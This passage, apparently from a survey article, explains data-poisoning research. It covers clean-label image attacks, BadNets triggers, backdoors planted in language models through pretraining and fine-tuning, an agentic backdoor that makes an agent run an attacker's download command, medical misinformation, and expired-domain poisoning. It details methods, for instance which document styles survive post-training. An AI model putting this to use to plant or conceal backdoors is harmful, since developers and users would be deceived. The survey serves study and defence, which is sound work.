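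To stop this, Shafahi and colleagues used many poisoned images, each made from a different base, and blended a copy of the target into each one at 20% or 30% opacity. This made it harder for the network to learn features that separated the target from all the poisoned images. With 50 poisoned images, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. It worked on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and on 70% of airplanes chosen because the network already classified them with the least confidence. The network was small and classified only 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly.

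Feature collision also depends on knowing the victim's network, since another network would compute different features. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) tried to overcome this by surrounding the target with several poisoned images, made so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. If the final layer draws a straight boundary and puts all the poisoned images on one side, any weighted average of them, including the target, must be on that side too. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes the result as a boundary that envelops the poisoned frogs and the airplane among them.

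### Gradient matching

An attacker who could set labels could just add the target picture to the training set with the wrong label. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to get nearly the same effect with correctly labelled images.

The gradient describes how each example pushes the model's parameters during training. An attacker can calculate how a mislabelled target would push them, then alter other images so that their combined push points the same way. In a toy model with two parameters, suppose the mislabelled target would push them by (3, 4), while one poisoned image pushes by (4, 2) and another by (2, 6). Neither image alone pushes in the target's direction, but together they push by (6, 8), which is in the same direction as (3, 4).

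Geiping and colleagues measure the mismatch as

$$B = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\; \sum_i g_i \rangle}{\|g_t\|\;\|\sum_i g_i\|}$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the mislabelled target and $g_i$ that of poisoned image $i$. The value is 0 when the combined push points in exactly the same direction as the target's, and 1 when the two are at right angles. The attacker adjusts the pixels to make $B$ as small as possible, without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount.

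Geiping and colleagues proved that if the directions stay aligned throughout training and the steps aren't too large, every step that lowers the victim's loss also lowers the attacker's. The proof assumes the alignment that the attacker needs. They optimised the images against a single trained network, whereas the victim's network starts from random parameters and passes through many states. In practice, the alignment still stayed positive throughout the training of a poisoned network, while training a clean network pushed it away from the attacker's goal.

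Gradient matching also needs much less computing than MetaPoison, an earlier attack that approximated the two-level problem by simulating several steps of training, on 24 networks at once, for each adjustment to the poison. Geiping and colleagues calculate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, while gradient matching took less than four hours.

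The gradient matching attack poisoned 0.05% of ImageNet and changed each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Networks trained from scratch on the poisoned data misclassified the target picture 80% of the time. On a smaller dataset, with a poison rate of 1%, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison and 1.25% for feature collision. Each success rate comes from ten targets, with eight newly trained networks for each.

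Poisoning 0.05% of ImageNet means altering more than 500 photographs to change how a model classifies one. The attack also succeeded less often when the attacker knew less about the model. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design. The attacker's label was the model's top prediction in one of five runs and among its top five predictions in all of them.

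### Why a model learns a trigger

Feature collision and gradient matching need a target chosen in advance, but a backdoor works on any input with the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this for image classifiers. In its scenario, a customer pays an outside company to train a network or downloads one already trained. The attacker supplies the network and so controls all of the training, including the labels, but the network has to pass the customer's tests.

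In their best-known experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a network to classify American traffic signs. They copied some of the training pictures of stop signs, added a small yellow square to each copy, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs.

A simplified model shows why training picks up the square. Suppose the network calculates a score for "stop" as

$$s = a + v\,t$$

and answers "stop" if $s$ is positive. Here $a$ is the evidence from the sign's shape, colour and lettering, $t$ is 1 if the yellow square is present and 0 if not, and $v$ is a weight that training can adjust. For a typical stop sign, $a$ is 4. The poisoned copies have the same shape, colour and lettering but a different label. Training could satisfy their labels by reducing $a$, but the network would then get ordinary stop signs wrong. If it sets $v$ to −10 instead, poisoned signs score −6 and ordinary ones still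 score 4, so every label fits.

The clean data does not counteract this solution, because the change an example makes to $v$ is proportional to $t$, which is 0 for every clean image. Only the poisoned images change $v$, and they all move it in the same direction. The trigger becomes a shortcut, a simple feature that predicts the label more reliably than anything else in those images.

The same equation shows why ordinary tests miss a backdoor. The customer's test images don't contain the trigger, so $t$ is 0 in all of them, and the score is the same whether $v$ is 0 or −10. Testing on more clean images wouldn't help. The customer would have to guess the trigger or examine the network itself, as many detection methods do.

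A real network starts with no weight for a yellow square, so it must learn to detect one using its existing layers. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that deep networks have enough capacity to memorise poisoned examples without losing much accuracy on ordinary ones. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present.

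BadNets tested three triggers on traffic signs: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The attack success rates were 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7%, respectively. Accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned data. The researchers also put a real yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

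In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, the trigger was a bright pixel or a small pattern in one corner, and the network was trained to classify each marked digit as the next one up. It did so for more than 99% of marked images, and its error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of a network trained only on clean images. The attack worked even when marked images made up 10% of the training set, a modest share for an attacker who ran the training but a very large one for an outsider.

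Further training on clean data doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took another of their backdoored networks, which misread any sign with a yellow square, and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. It classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the square. When they first strengthened the connections to the trigger neurons twentyfold, the figures were 68.3% and 45.1%. This made the backdoor stronger but also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs, which a customer might notice.

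Under the NIST taxonomy, the *BadNets* scenario counts as model poisoning because the attacker delivers the finished network. An outsider who can't set labels has a harder task. If they add a trigger to correctly labelled pictures of dogs, the network can already recognise the dogs without it. The loss on those pictures is therefore low, so training on them barely changes the trigger's weight.

Two later attacks dealt with this. The clean-label backdoor attack, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2018, slightly alters each picture to make it hard to classify, then adds the trigger, so the trigger becomes the easiest clue to the label. The hidden-trigger attack, by Aniruddha Saha and colleagues in 2019, uses feature collision to make poisoned pictures that look normal but have the features of a picture with the trigger, so the trigger never appears in the training set. Researchers have since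 planted backdoors in language models and satellite image classifiers.

### How the attacks fare in realistic tests

By 2020 many papers had reported high success rates, but each team had tested its attack differently. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, re-created the original experiments for four clean-label attacks and got success rates from 69% to 92%. They then changed one condition at a time.

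Data augmentation made the attacks much less effective. Developers routinely train networks on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image, which disturbs the precise pattern of pixels that the poison relies on. With augmentation and a more common training algorithm, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of the convex polytope attack, which surrounds its target with poisoned images, fell from 88% to 19%. Some of the original experiments had used networks that few developers would choose. Others were presented as tests of transfer learning but retrained the network on data it had already seen. Feature collision, convex polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor each succeeded less than 20% of the time against a type of network that the attacker hadn't prepared for.

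Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested the attacks under the same conditions on small photographs, poisoning 1% of the training data and changing each pixel value by at most 8. They also tested two newer attacks, gradient matching and bullseye polytope, which refines the convex polytope attack.

| Attack | Original conditions | Final layer retrained, known network | Final layer retrained, unknown network | Trained from scratch |
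|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26% |

Attacks on a single image also tended to fail if that image changed. When the researchers flipped the target image from left to right, feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time. In practice, an attacker who wanted a camera to misidentify a particular car would have to know almost exactly what the photograph would look like.

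Some of the supposedly "clean" images were visibly altered. One attack had made a cat unrecognisable, and a person checking labels would probably have thrown the image out. Other results came from small samples. Experiments in the original feature collision and convex polytope papers had only 30 and 50 trials respectively, mostly on one or two hand-picked pairs of classes, and success varied greatly from pair to pair.

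Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the poison rate is a poor basis for comparing attacks. They held it at 1% while changing the size of the training set, and success rates changed with no consistent trend. Feature collision did better than convex polytope at some sizes and worse at others. A claim that one attack needs a poison rate of 1% and another needs 2% therefore means little unless the training sets were the same size.

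These findings greatly weaken the case that an outsider could easily have used the clean-label attacks of 2018 and 2019. They apply less to *BadNets*, because the common test excluded attackers who can set labels or run the training. The low figures are also averages over random targets. An attacker who can choose among several targets would pick the easiest, as Shafahi and colleagues did with their airplanes, and may need to succeed only once.

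Later attacks regained some of the lost effectiveness. Geiping and colleagues had designed their poison to account for data augmentation. In one of their tests, the victim's use of augmentation cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5%, and poison designed for augmentation raised it to 91%. On the common test, they raised the average success rate to about 41% by designing the poison against six networks of three types. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) used an image generator to create better starting pictures instead of altering existing ones.

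Researchers have also recombined older techniques. Zhao and colleagues describe a method by Jha and others that plants a backdoor by changing only labels, and one by Fowl and others that uses aligned gradients to damage a model's general performance. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed a standard benchmark five years earlier, but Zhao and colleagues still list standard benchmarks among the field's unmet needs.

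## Poisoning language models

A language model learns from a large part of the public web and then goes through post-training on other data. An attacker who plants text on the web therefore has two new problems. The planted text makes up a tiny share of the training data, and post-training may erase what the model learned from it.

### What a model learns from a planted document

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. For a document with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the loss is

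$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that come next. An attacker who wants a phrase to trigger a behaviour can therefore write documents in which an example of the behaviour follows the phrase. Training on these documents makes the model more likely to produce the behaviour after the phrase.

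Adding enough clean text to the training data could wear a backdoor away, because a language model has no separate weight for each phrase and every clean document shifts parameters that the backdoor also uses. The effect might be small if the trigger phrase appears only in the attacker's documents, because no clean document would then contradict them, just as no clean picture counteracted the yellow square on the stop signs.

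Before 2025, experiments on pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data. In 2024, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. If success depends on that share, larger models should be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal, is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 13 billion parameters then needs 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, about as much text as two thousand novels.

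Post-training makes backdoors harder to plant and to measure. A pretrained model continues whatever text it gets, including harmful text, so researchers cannot tell whether a trigger makes it comply with harmful requests until they have trained it to refuse them. Researchers who want to study a backdoor as it forms during pretraining therefore need a behaviour that would be unusual in any model.

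### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tried to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount. They trained three models for each set-up, 72 in all.

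To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss above. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as unpredictable as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the output had visibly broken down by that point.

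The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked in the largest model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

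"Near-constant" refers to the number of documents needed to cross the threshold; the size of the effect varied more. According to charts published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 520 in the other three. The smallest model was therefore the least affected, although it had the highest poison rate. With 500 documents, all four models ended between about 355 and 460.

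Model size and the amount of training data grew together in the main experiment, so their effects could have cancelled out. Extra runs with half and twice the data help to separate the two effects. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text the training data contained.

The poisoned documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and the study didn't test whether shorter ones work as well, so the result doesn't show that any 250 pages would be enough. It also doesn't show that 250 is a special number. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could get a single page into the training data could make that page longer. On this view, the main obstacle is getting any text into the data.

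A second set of experiments tested a different behaviour and needed less compute. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had processed the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, regardless of the poison rate.

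The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into the same training batch. The model's parameters change once per batch, and the researchers suspect that the model has to go through a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. If an attacker's pages were scattered at random through an enormous corpus, they would be spread across batches without any extra effort.

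### Clean training after the poison

The German backdoor faded slowly when training continued on clean text. In one test, the researchers added five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's pretraining, then trained on the remaining 995 clean batches. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so most of the decline came early, and the backdoor was still present when training ended. How fast it faded depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but the researchers drew no general rule because they had only three mixtures to compare.

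Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. At first, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes activated it. After a little clean training, they mostly stopped doing so, while the real trigger still worked. This would help an attacker whose documents come early in training, because testers would be less likely to discover the backdoor by accidentally using a similar string.

Further training aimed at the planted behaviour was much more effective. Fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples in which it answered German questions in English cut the attack success rate almost to zero. In a poisoned version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30%. The examples didn't contain the trigger, but they trained directly against the behaviour that the trigger produced. Developers do train against harmful answers, so the test is a fair model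 of a backdoor that unlocks those. It is weaker evidence about behaviour that no developer would think to train against.

Earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive later training was mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor planted in pretraining to make models produce gibberish survived both fine-tuning and preference training, while one that unlocked harmful answers mostly didn't. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in larger models, but they had planted theirs through fine-tuning, not pretraining.

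### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

An attacker who can alter the fine-tuning data has a much smaller dataset to poison. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on harmless questions, harmful questions with refusals, and poisoned examples, in which a harmful question contained a trigger and had a compliant answer. They increased the clean data from about 1,000 examples to 100,000. The attack success rate again depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The poisoned models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

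GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, gave the same pattern. For the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all. In the formula that fitted these results best, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is hardly growth at all. (Many other formulas would fit about as well, as the researchers admit.)

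The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, mattered far more than the amount of clean data. Cutting it to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely.

These attacks need a trigger. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested a targeted attack without one, in which the model mentions something the attacker has chosen whenever it does a particular task. For example, a model that writes poems from titles might keep mentioning the same country. This would suit an attacker who wants to promote something, since ordinary users would set it off just by asking the model to do that task.

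The team added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. They tried 16 versions of the attack on each model. The average success rate on the poem task was 38.8%, but for 11 of the 12 models the rate exceeded 70% with the version that worked best on that model. The highest rate was 91.5%. On unrelated tasks, the planted word appeared in less than 0.5% of answers on average, and scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

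The 70% figure is a worst case because it uses the most successful of 16 attempts for each model. Success was also lower on two story-writing tasks, averaging 22.0% and 12.3%. Training repeated each poisoned example six times, so the ten examples had more influence than they would have had in a single pass.

The content of the poisoned examples mattered more than the choice of model. Mentioning the planted word five times in each example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate, from 26.0% to 57.7% when the word was always the same. Success fell as the answers got longer. The models could also learn a category instead of a word. When the ten examples contained seven different years from a chosen range, the models produced 39 different years on average, most of which had not appeared in the examples. This failed with celebrities' names, where the models mostly repeated the two or three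 names they had been given.

Most of these runs used LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. The attacks' mean success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning dilutes the poison across many more parameters. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for it, and the GPT-3.5 experiments show that a lower learning rate alone makes poisoning harder, so it isn't clear how much of the protection comes from ordinary fine-tuning itself.

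### From poisoned web text to a working agent

A backdoor in an agent can do more harm than one that makes a model useless by filling its output with gibberish, because the agent can do damage on someone's computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* whether an attacker could plant such a backdoor with web text alone and have it survive everything the developer did afterwards.

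They pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing commands for a computer's command line. They first fine-tuned the model on about 150,000 sample answers, roughly half of them about command-line work. They then used preference training on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 tasks that a program could check.

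The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time, so one fixed command gives open-ended control of the machine. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the agent's output contained the command. They didn't run the command, but another model judged a sample of these outputs and found that 98.5% of those produced by the more successful of two triggers would have worked, as would 93.7% of those produced by the other.

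One trigger was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place where the agent would find it, such as in a message or on a web page. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker wouldn't need the access at the time of use that backdoors otherwise require.

The team also compared two kinds of poisoned document. One kind demonstrated the behaviour in a made-up conversation, where a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The other stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update that mentioned in passing what should happen at such a path. The attacker in this scenario doesn't know how the developer will format conversations, so the demonstrations used 32 public formats and left out the one the finished agent would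 use.

With a poison rate of 0.1%, the finished agents had these average success rates over three training runs:

| Trigger and style of poison | Measure | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company path, rule stated | Best of 32 | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Company path, rule stated | Single attempt | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Company path, demonstrated | Best of 32 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
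| Rare string, rule stated | Best of 32 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, rule stated | Single attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Rare string, demonstrated | Best of 32 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

"Best of 32" means that the researchers gave the agent each request 32 times and counted the request as a success if the command appeared at least once. They argue that this suits a deployed agent, which meets the trigger many times and has to fail only once. That is reasonable for an attacker who can wait, but it makes a weak backdoor look strong. If every attempt had an independent chance $p$ of success, the best-of-32 rate would be

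$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

and a chance of 2% per attempt would give 48%. For the largest model and the company path, the choice of measure hardly matters, since half of all single attempts succeeded. For the middle model it turns 10.9% into 51.9%.

The formula also shows that success varied between requests. With the rare string, the largest model succeeded in 1.8% of single attempts. If all requests were alike, that would mean about 44% on the best-of-32 measure, but the actual figure was 10.5%. A minority of requests must have been much more vulnerable than the rest, and repeating the others 32 times achieved nothing.

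Results also varied a lot between training runs. For the company path with a stated rule, the best-of-32 rate ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% for the smallest model, 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle one and 87.9% to 96.7% for the largest. The first two ranges overlap, but every run of the largest model had a higher rate than any run of the other two.

Unpoisoned models never produced the command, and poisoned agents produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent. The poisoned agents' scores on ordinary tasks matched those of unpoisoned models, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have detected the poisoning.

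### Why the backdoor survived

Post-training didn't remove this backdoor, and its first stage made it much more effective. For the company path with a stated rule, the largest model's best-of-32 rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning on sample answers, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned to answer requests in the agent's format. Fine-tuning taught it to turn what it had learned, including the attacker's rule, into commands.

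Hu and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why a backdoor stated as a rule survives post-training better than one taught by demonstration. Demonstrations may teach the agent how to respond in a certain kind of conversation, which post-training then overwrites with thousands of clean conversations. A stated rule is more like a fact about the world, and the agent can still act on it because post-training teaches tool use without contradicting that fact. This fits other work in which researchers changed what a model treats as true by fine-tuning it on invented documents. However, the comparison wasn't perfectly even, because the stated rules came in 50 styles of document and the demonstrations in 20, and variety probably helps a backdoor carry over to new situations.

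The gap between the two triggers, 92.7% against 10.5%, may not be due to the trigger alone, because the kind of request also differed. The requests that contained a company path were about setting up software, where downloading and running a script is plausible. The requests with the rare string were about unrelated jobs, such as checking files or logs, and the researchers had excluded any that involved downloads or installation. The path trigger worked as often on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data as on paths that had.

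### Count or proportion

A poison rate of 0.1% sounds small, but in 100 billion tokens it is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents that produced gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates on their largest model, using the rare string and stated rules, with one training run at each rate. Their lowest rate used about as much poisoned text as the gibberish attack, divided into ten times as many documents:

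| Experiment | Documents | Tokens | Poison rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Reliable gibberish after the trigger |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% (best of 32) |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% (best of 32) |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0% (best of 32) |

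The 1.4% corresponds to 0.07% of single attempts, or about one in 1,400. The command never appeared without the trigger, so some trace of the poison survived, but the attack is very weak. The rate of 0.01% did slightly worse with twenty times as many documents, which the researchers attributed to chance.

They also tested the attack with exactly 250 planted documents. In five runs, which together covered all three model sizes and both triggers, the finished agents never produced the command. The finding that 250 documents suffice therefore doesn't carry over to this attack. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in nearly everything else. The experiment behind the 250-document finding planted a crude behaviour and measured it straight after pretraining, whereas this one planted an exact command and measured it after three stages of further training, in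 a format that didn't appear in the poisoned documents.

The agent attack could still require a constant number of poisoned documents, only a much larger one, but the data don't settle this. With 50,000 documents, the best-of-32 rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, each from a single run. The middle model's rate was even higher than its average with ten times as many documents at a poison rate of 0.1%. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their proportion explains this pattern, and because results varied so much between runs, it would take many more runs to find out which matters.

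For general damage, the proportion clearly does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, followed a power law in the poison rate $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

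Simple theory predicts that $a = 2$. A small amount of poison moves a well-trained model's parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. The parameters start at a minimum of the loss, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance, so a tenth of the poison should do a hundredth of the damage.

The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed during training. Halder and colleagues trace this to rare, extreme examples, which carry real information but are hard to tell from poison. In a simplified, exactly solvable model, the exponent depends on a number $q$ that describes how common extreme examples are. The exponent is $q/(q+2)$ when the model's size grows in step with its data, and $2 - 2/q$ when data are far more plentiful. For $q = 2$ these are 1/2 and 1, so cutting the poison to a hundredth would cut the damage to a tenth in the first case and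 to a hundredth in the second. It is still a conjecture that the same thing happens inside a language model.

All clean training text counteracts a general decline in the model's quality, but it does little to weaken a backdoor because it seldom contains the trigger.

### False medical facts

Misinformation falls somewhere in between. A false claim about a vaccine needs no trigger, but it competes with true claims about the same vaccine elsewhere in the data. Alber and colleagues published an experiment on this in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. A US health agency summarized the experiment in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (AHRQ PSNet, 2025).

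A team at New York University started with the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. According to TechSpot, they had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation on 60 medical topics and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material with it. The resulting models made more false claims about the poisoned topics and gave more harmful answers on other medical subjects. The team then tried smaller amounts. In the smallest attack, according to Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content increased by 4.8%. The attack took 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate.

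The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, so Tangermann exaggerates in describing the model as falling apart at this rate. The test results are more worrying than an obvious failure, because a hospital relying on such tests would have no warning. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, draws the same lesson from the study. According to TechSpot, later instruction tuning and careful prompting didn't repair the models.

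The New York team estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training data, would take 40,000 articles and cost under 100 dollars. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much data, so the estimate assumes that the attack depends on the proportion of poisoned data. If it depended on the number of articles instead, as the gibberish backdoor did, 2,000 might still be enough. Proportion seems the safer assumption here, because a larger corpus contains more true statements about vaccines to outweigh the false ones, but none of these experiments tested it. At these prices the difference would hardly matter to an attacker, who would spend far more effort getting the articles into the training data either way.

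### Whether larger models are easier to poison

The studies agree that size alone doesn't protect a model from poisoning, but they disagree about whether larger models are easier to poison. Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments found that bigger models trained on more data were about as easy to poison as small ones, while Hu and colleagues' agent experiments found that bigger models were much easier to poison. The results differ partly because Hu and colleagues gave every model size the same 100 billion tokens in their main comparison, so the larger models had no extra clean text to dilute the poison, whereas Souly and colleagues gave larger models more data. The two findings could both be explained if larger models learn more from each poisoned document and extra clean text slightly weakens the poison. Souly and colleagues had used similar reasoning to reconcile their result with a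 2024 study by Dillon Bowen and colleagues, which found larger models more susceptible to poisoning.

Two further studies don't fit this account. Sun and colleagues tested models from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters and found no consistent link between model size and the success of fine-tuning attacks. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that post-training removed more of the poison from larger models.

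The poison made models prefer one company over a rival, such as one aircraft maker over another, at poisoning rates from 0.001% to 0.1%. Straight after pretraining, the preference was about equally strong in models of every size. After fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This is the reverse of what happened to the agents. However, these models were smaller, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the poison planted a mild preference rather than an exact command. Larger models may retain a distinctive rule but lose a faint bias, though testing this would require planting both in the same models.

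### Models at the current frontier

The largest model that any of these teams poisoned from the start of pretraining had 13 billion parameters, and the largest that went through the full course of agent training had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger. They expect such models to be at least as vulnerable, extrapolating from the three sizes they tested, where success rose with size. Anthropic is more cautious about the gibberish result, saying it is unclear how far the pattern holds in larger models or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code.

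Frontier developers also train their models differently. Many now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality text, and nobody has published a test of whether poison survives it. The agent experiments used reinforcement learning on 200 short tasks, which the agent answered in a single step each. A commercial agent's training is likely to be far longer, which could gradually remove a backdoor or make it easier to use, as fine-tuning did in these experiments.

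Both main studies planted simple backdoors. Hu and colleagues don't know whether a backdoor could survive if it required judgement, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program an agent edits. A fixed command is also the easiest kind of payload to catch, because a developer can block or question commands before they run. If the flaw were different each time, a monitor would have no fixed pattern to look for.

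## How poison gets into training sets

In the language model experiments described so far, researchers mixed the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider has to get it there through other people's systems. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that hundreds of papers assume an attacker can do this and study only what would happen next, and it tests that assumption.

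### From a web page to a training set

A program called a crawler collects pretraining text by visiting web pages and storing copies. Many developers skip this step and start from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a new crawl roughly every month. Software then extracts the text from each page, and filters remove pages that are in the wrong language, look like junk or duplicate other pages. The rest goes into the training set. Wikipedia is an exception, because it forbids crawlers on the live site and publishes complete copies, called dumps, that anyone can download.

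Large image datasets are often published as lists of links to images. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion captions, each with the web address of a picture. The pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and publishing them would raise copyright and privacy problems, so anyone who wants to train on LAION-5B has to download them from the original sites.

### Expired domains

The dataset's list of addresses stays the same, but the pictures at those addresses can change. Website owners rent their domain names and lose them if they stop paying. Whoever rents the name next can put any picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the dataset's makers saw one picture and later users download another. The attacker can't change the captions or add new links.

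"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could control by buying expired domains. The researchers looked up every domain in the datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar was also offering it. They excluded domains held by speculators, which are often expensive and slow to buy, then ranked the rest by images per dollar and added up the images from the top of the list. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

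Older datasets contain more dead links. About 6.5% of the images in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, were on expired domains, compared with 0.7% for LAION-400M, which dates from 2021. Even new datasets are vulnerable. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on the day of its release $1,000 would have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links and some domains had expired in that time.

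The attack works only if people still download the pictures. To check this, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year. They received about 15 million a month, many from unrelated crawlers. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the pictures they controlled, and if those pictures made up at least half of its requests. Even by this strict test, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The researchers answered every request for a picture with a "not found" error, so they poisoned none.

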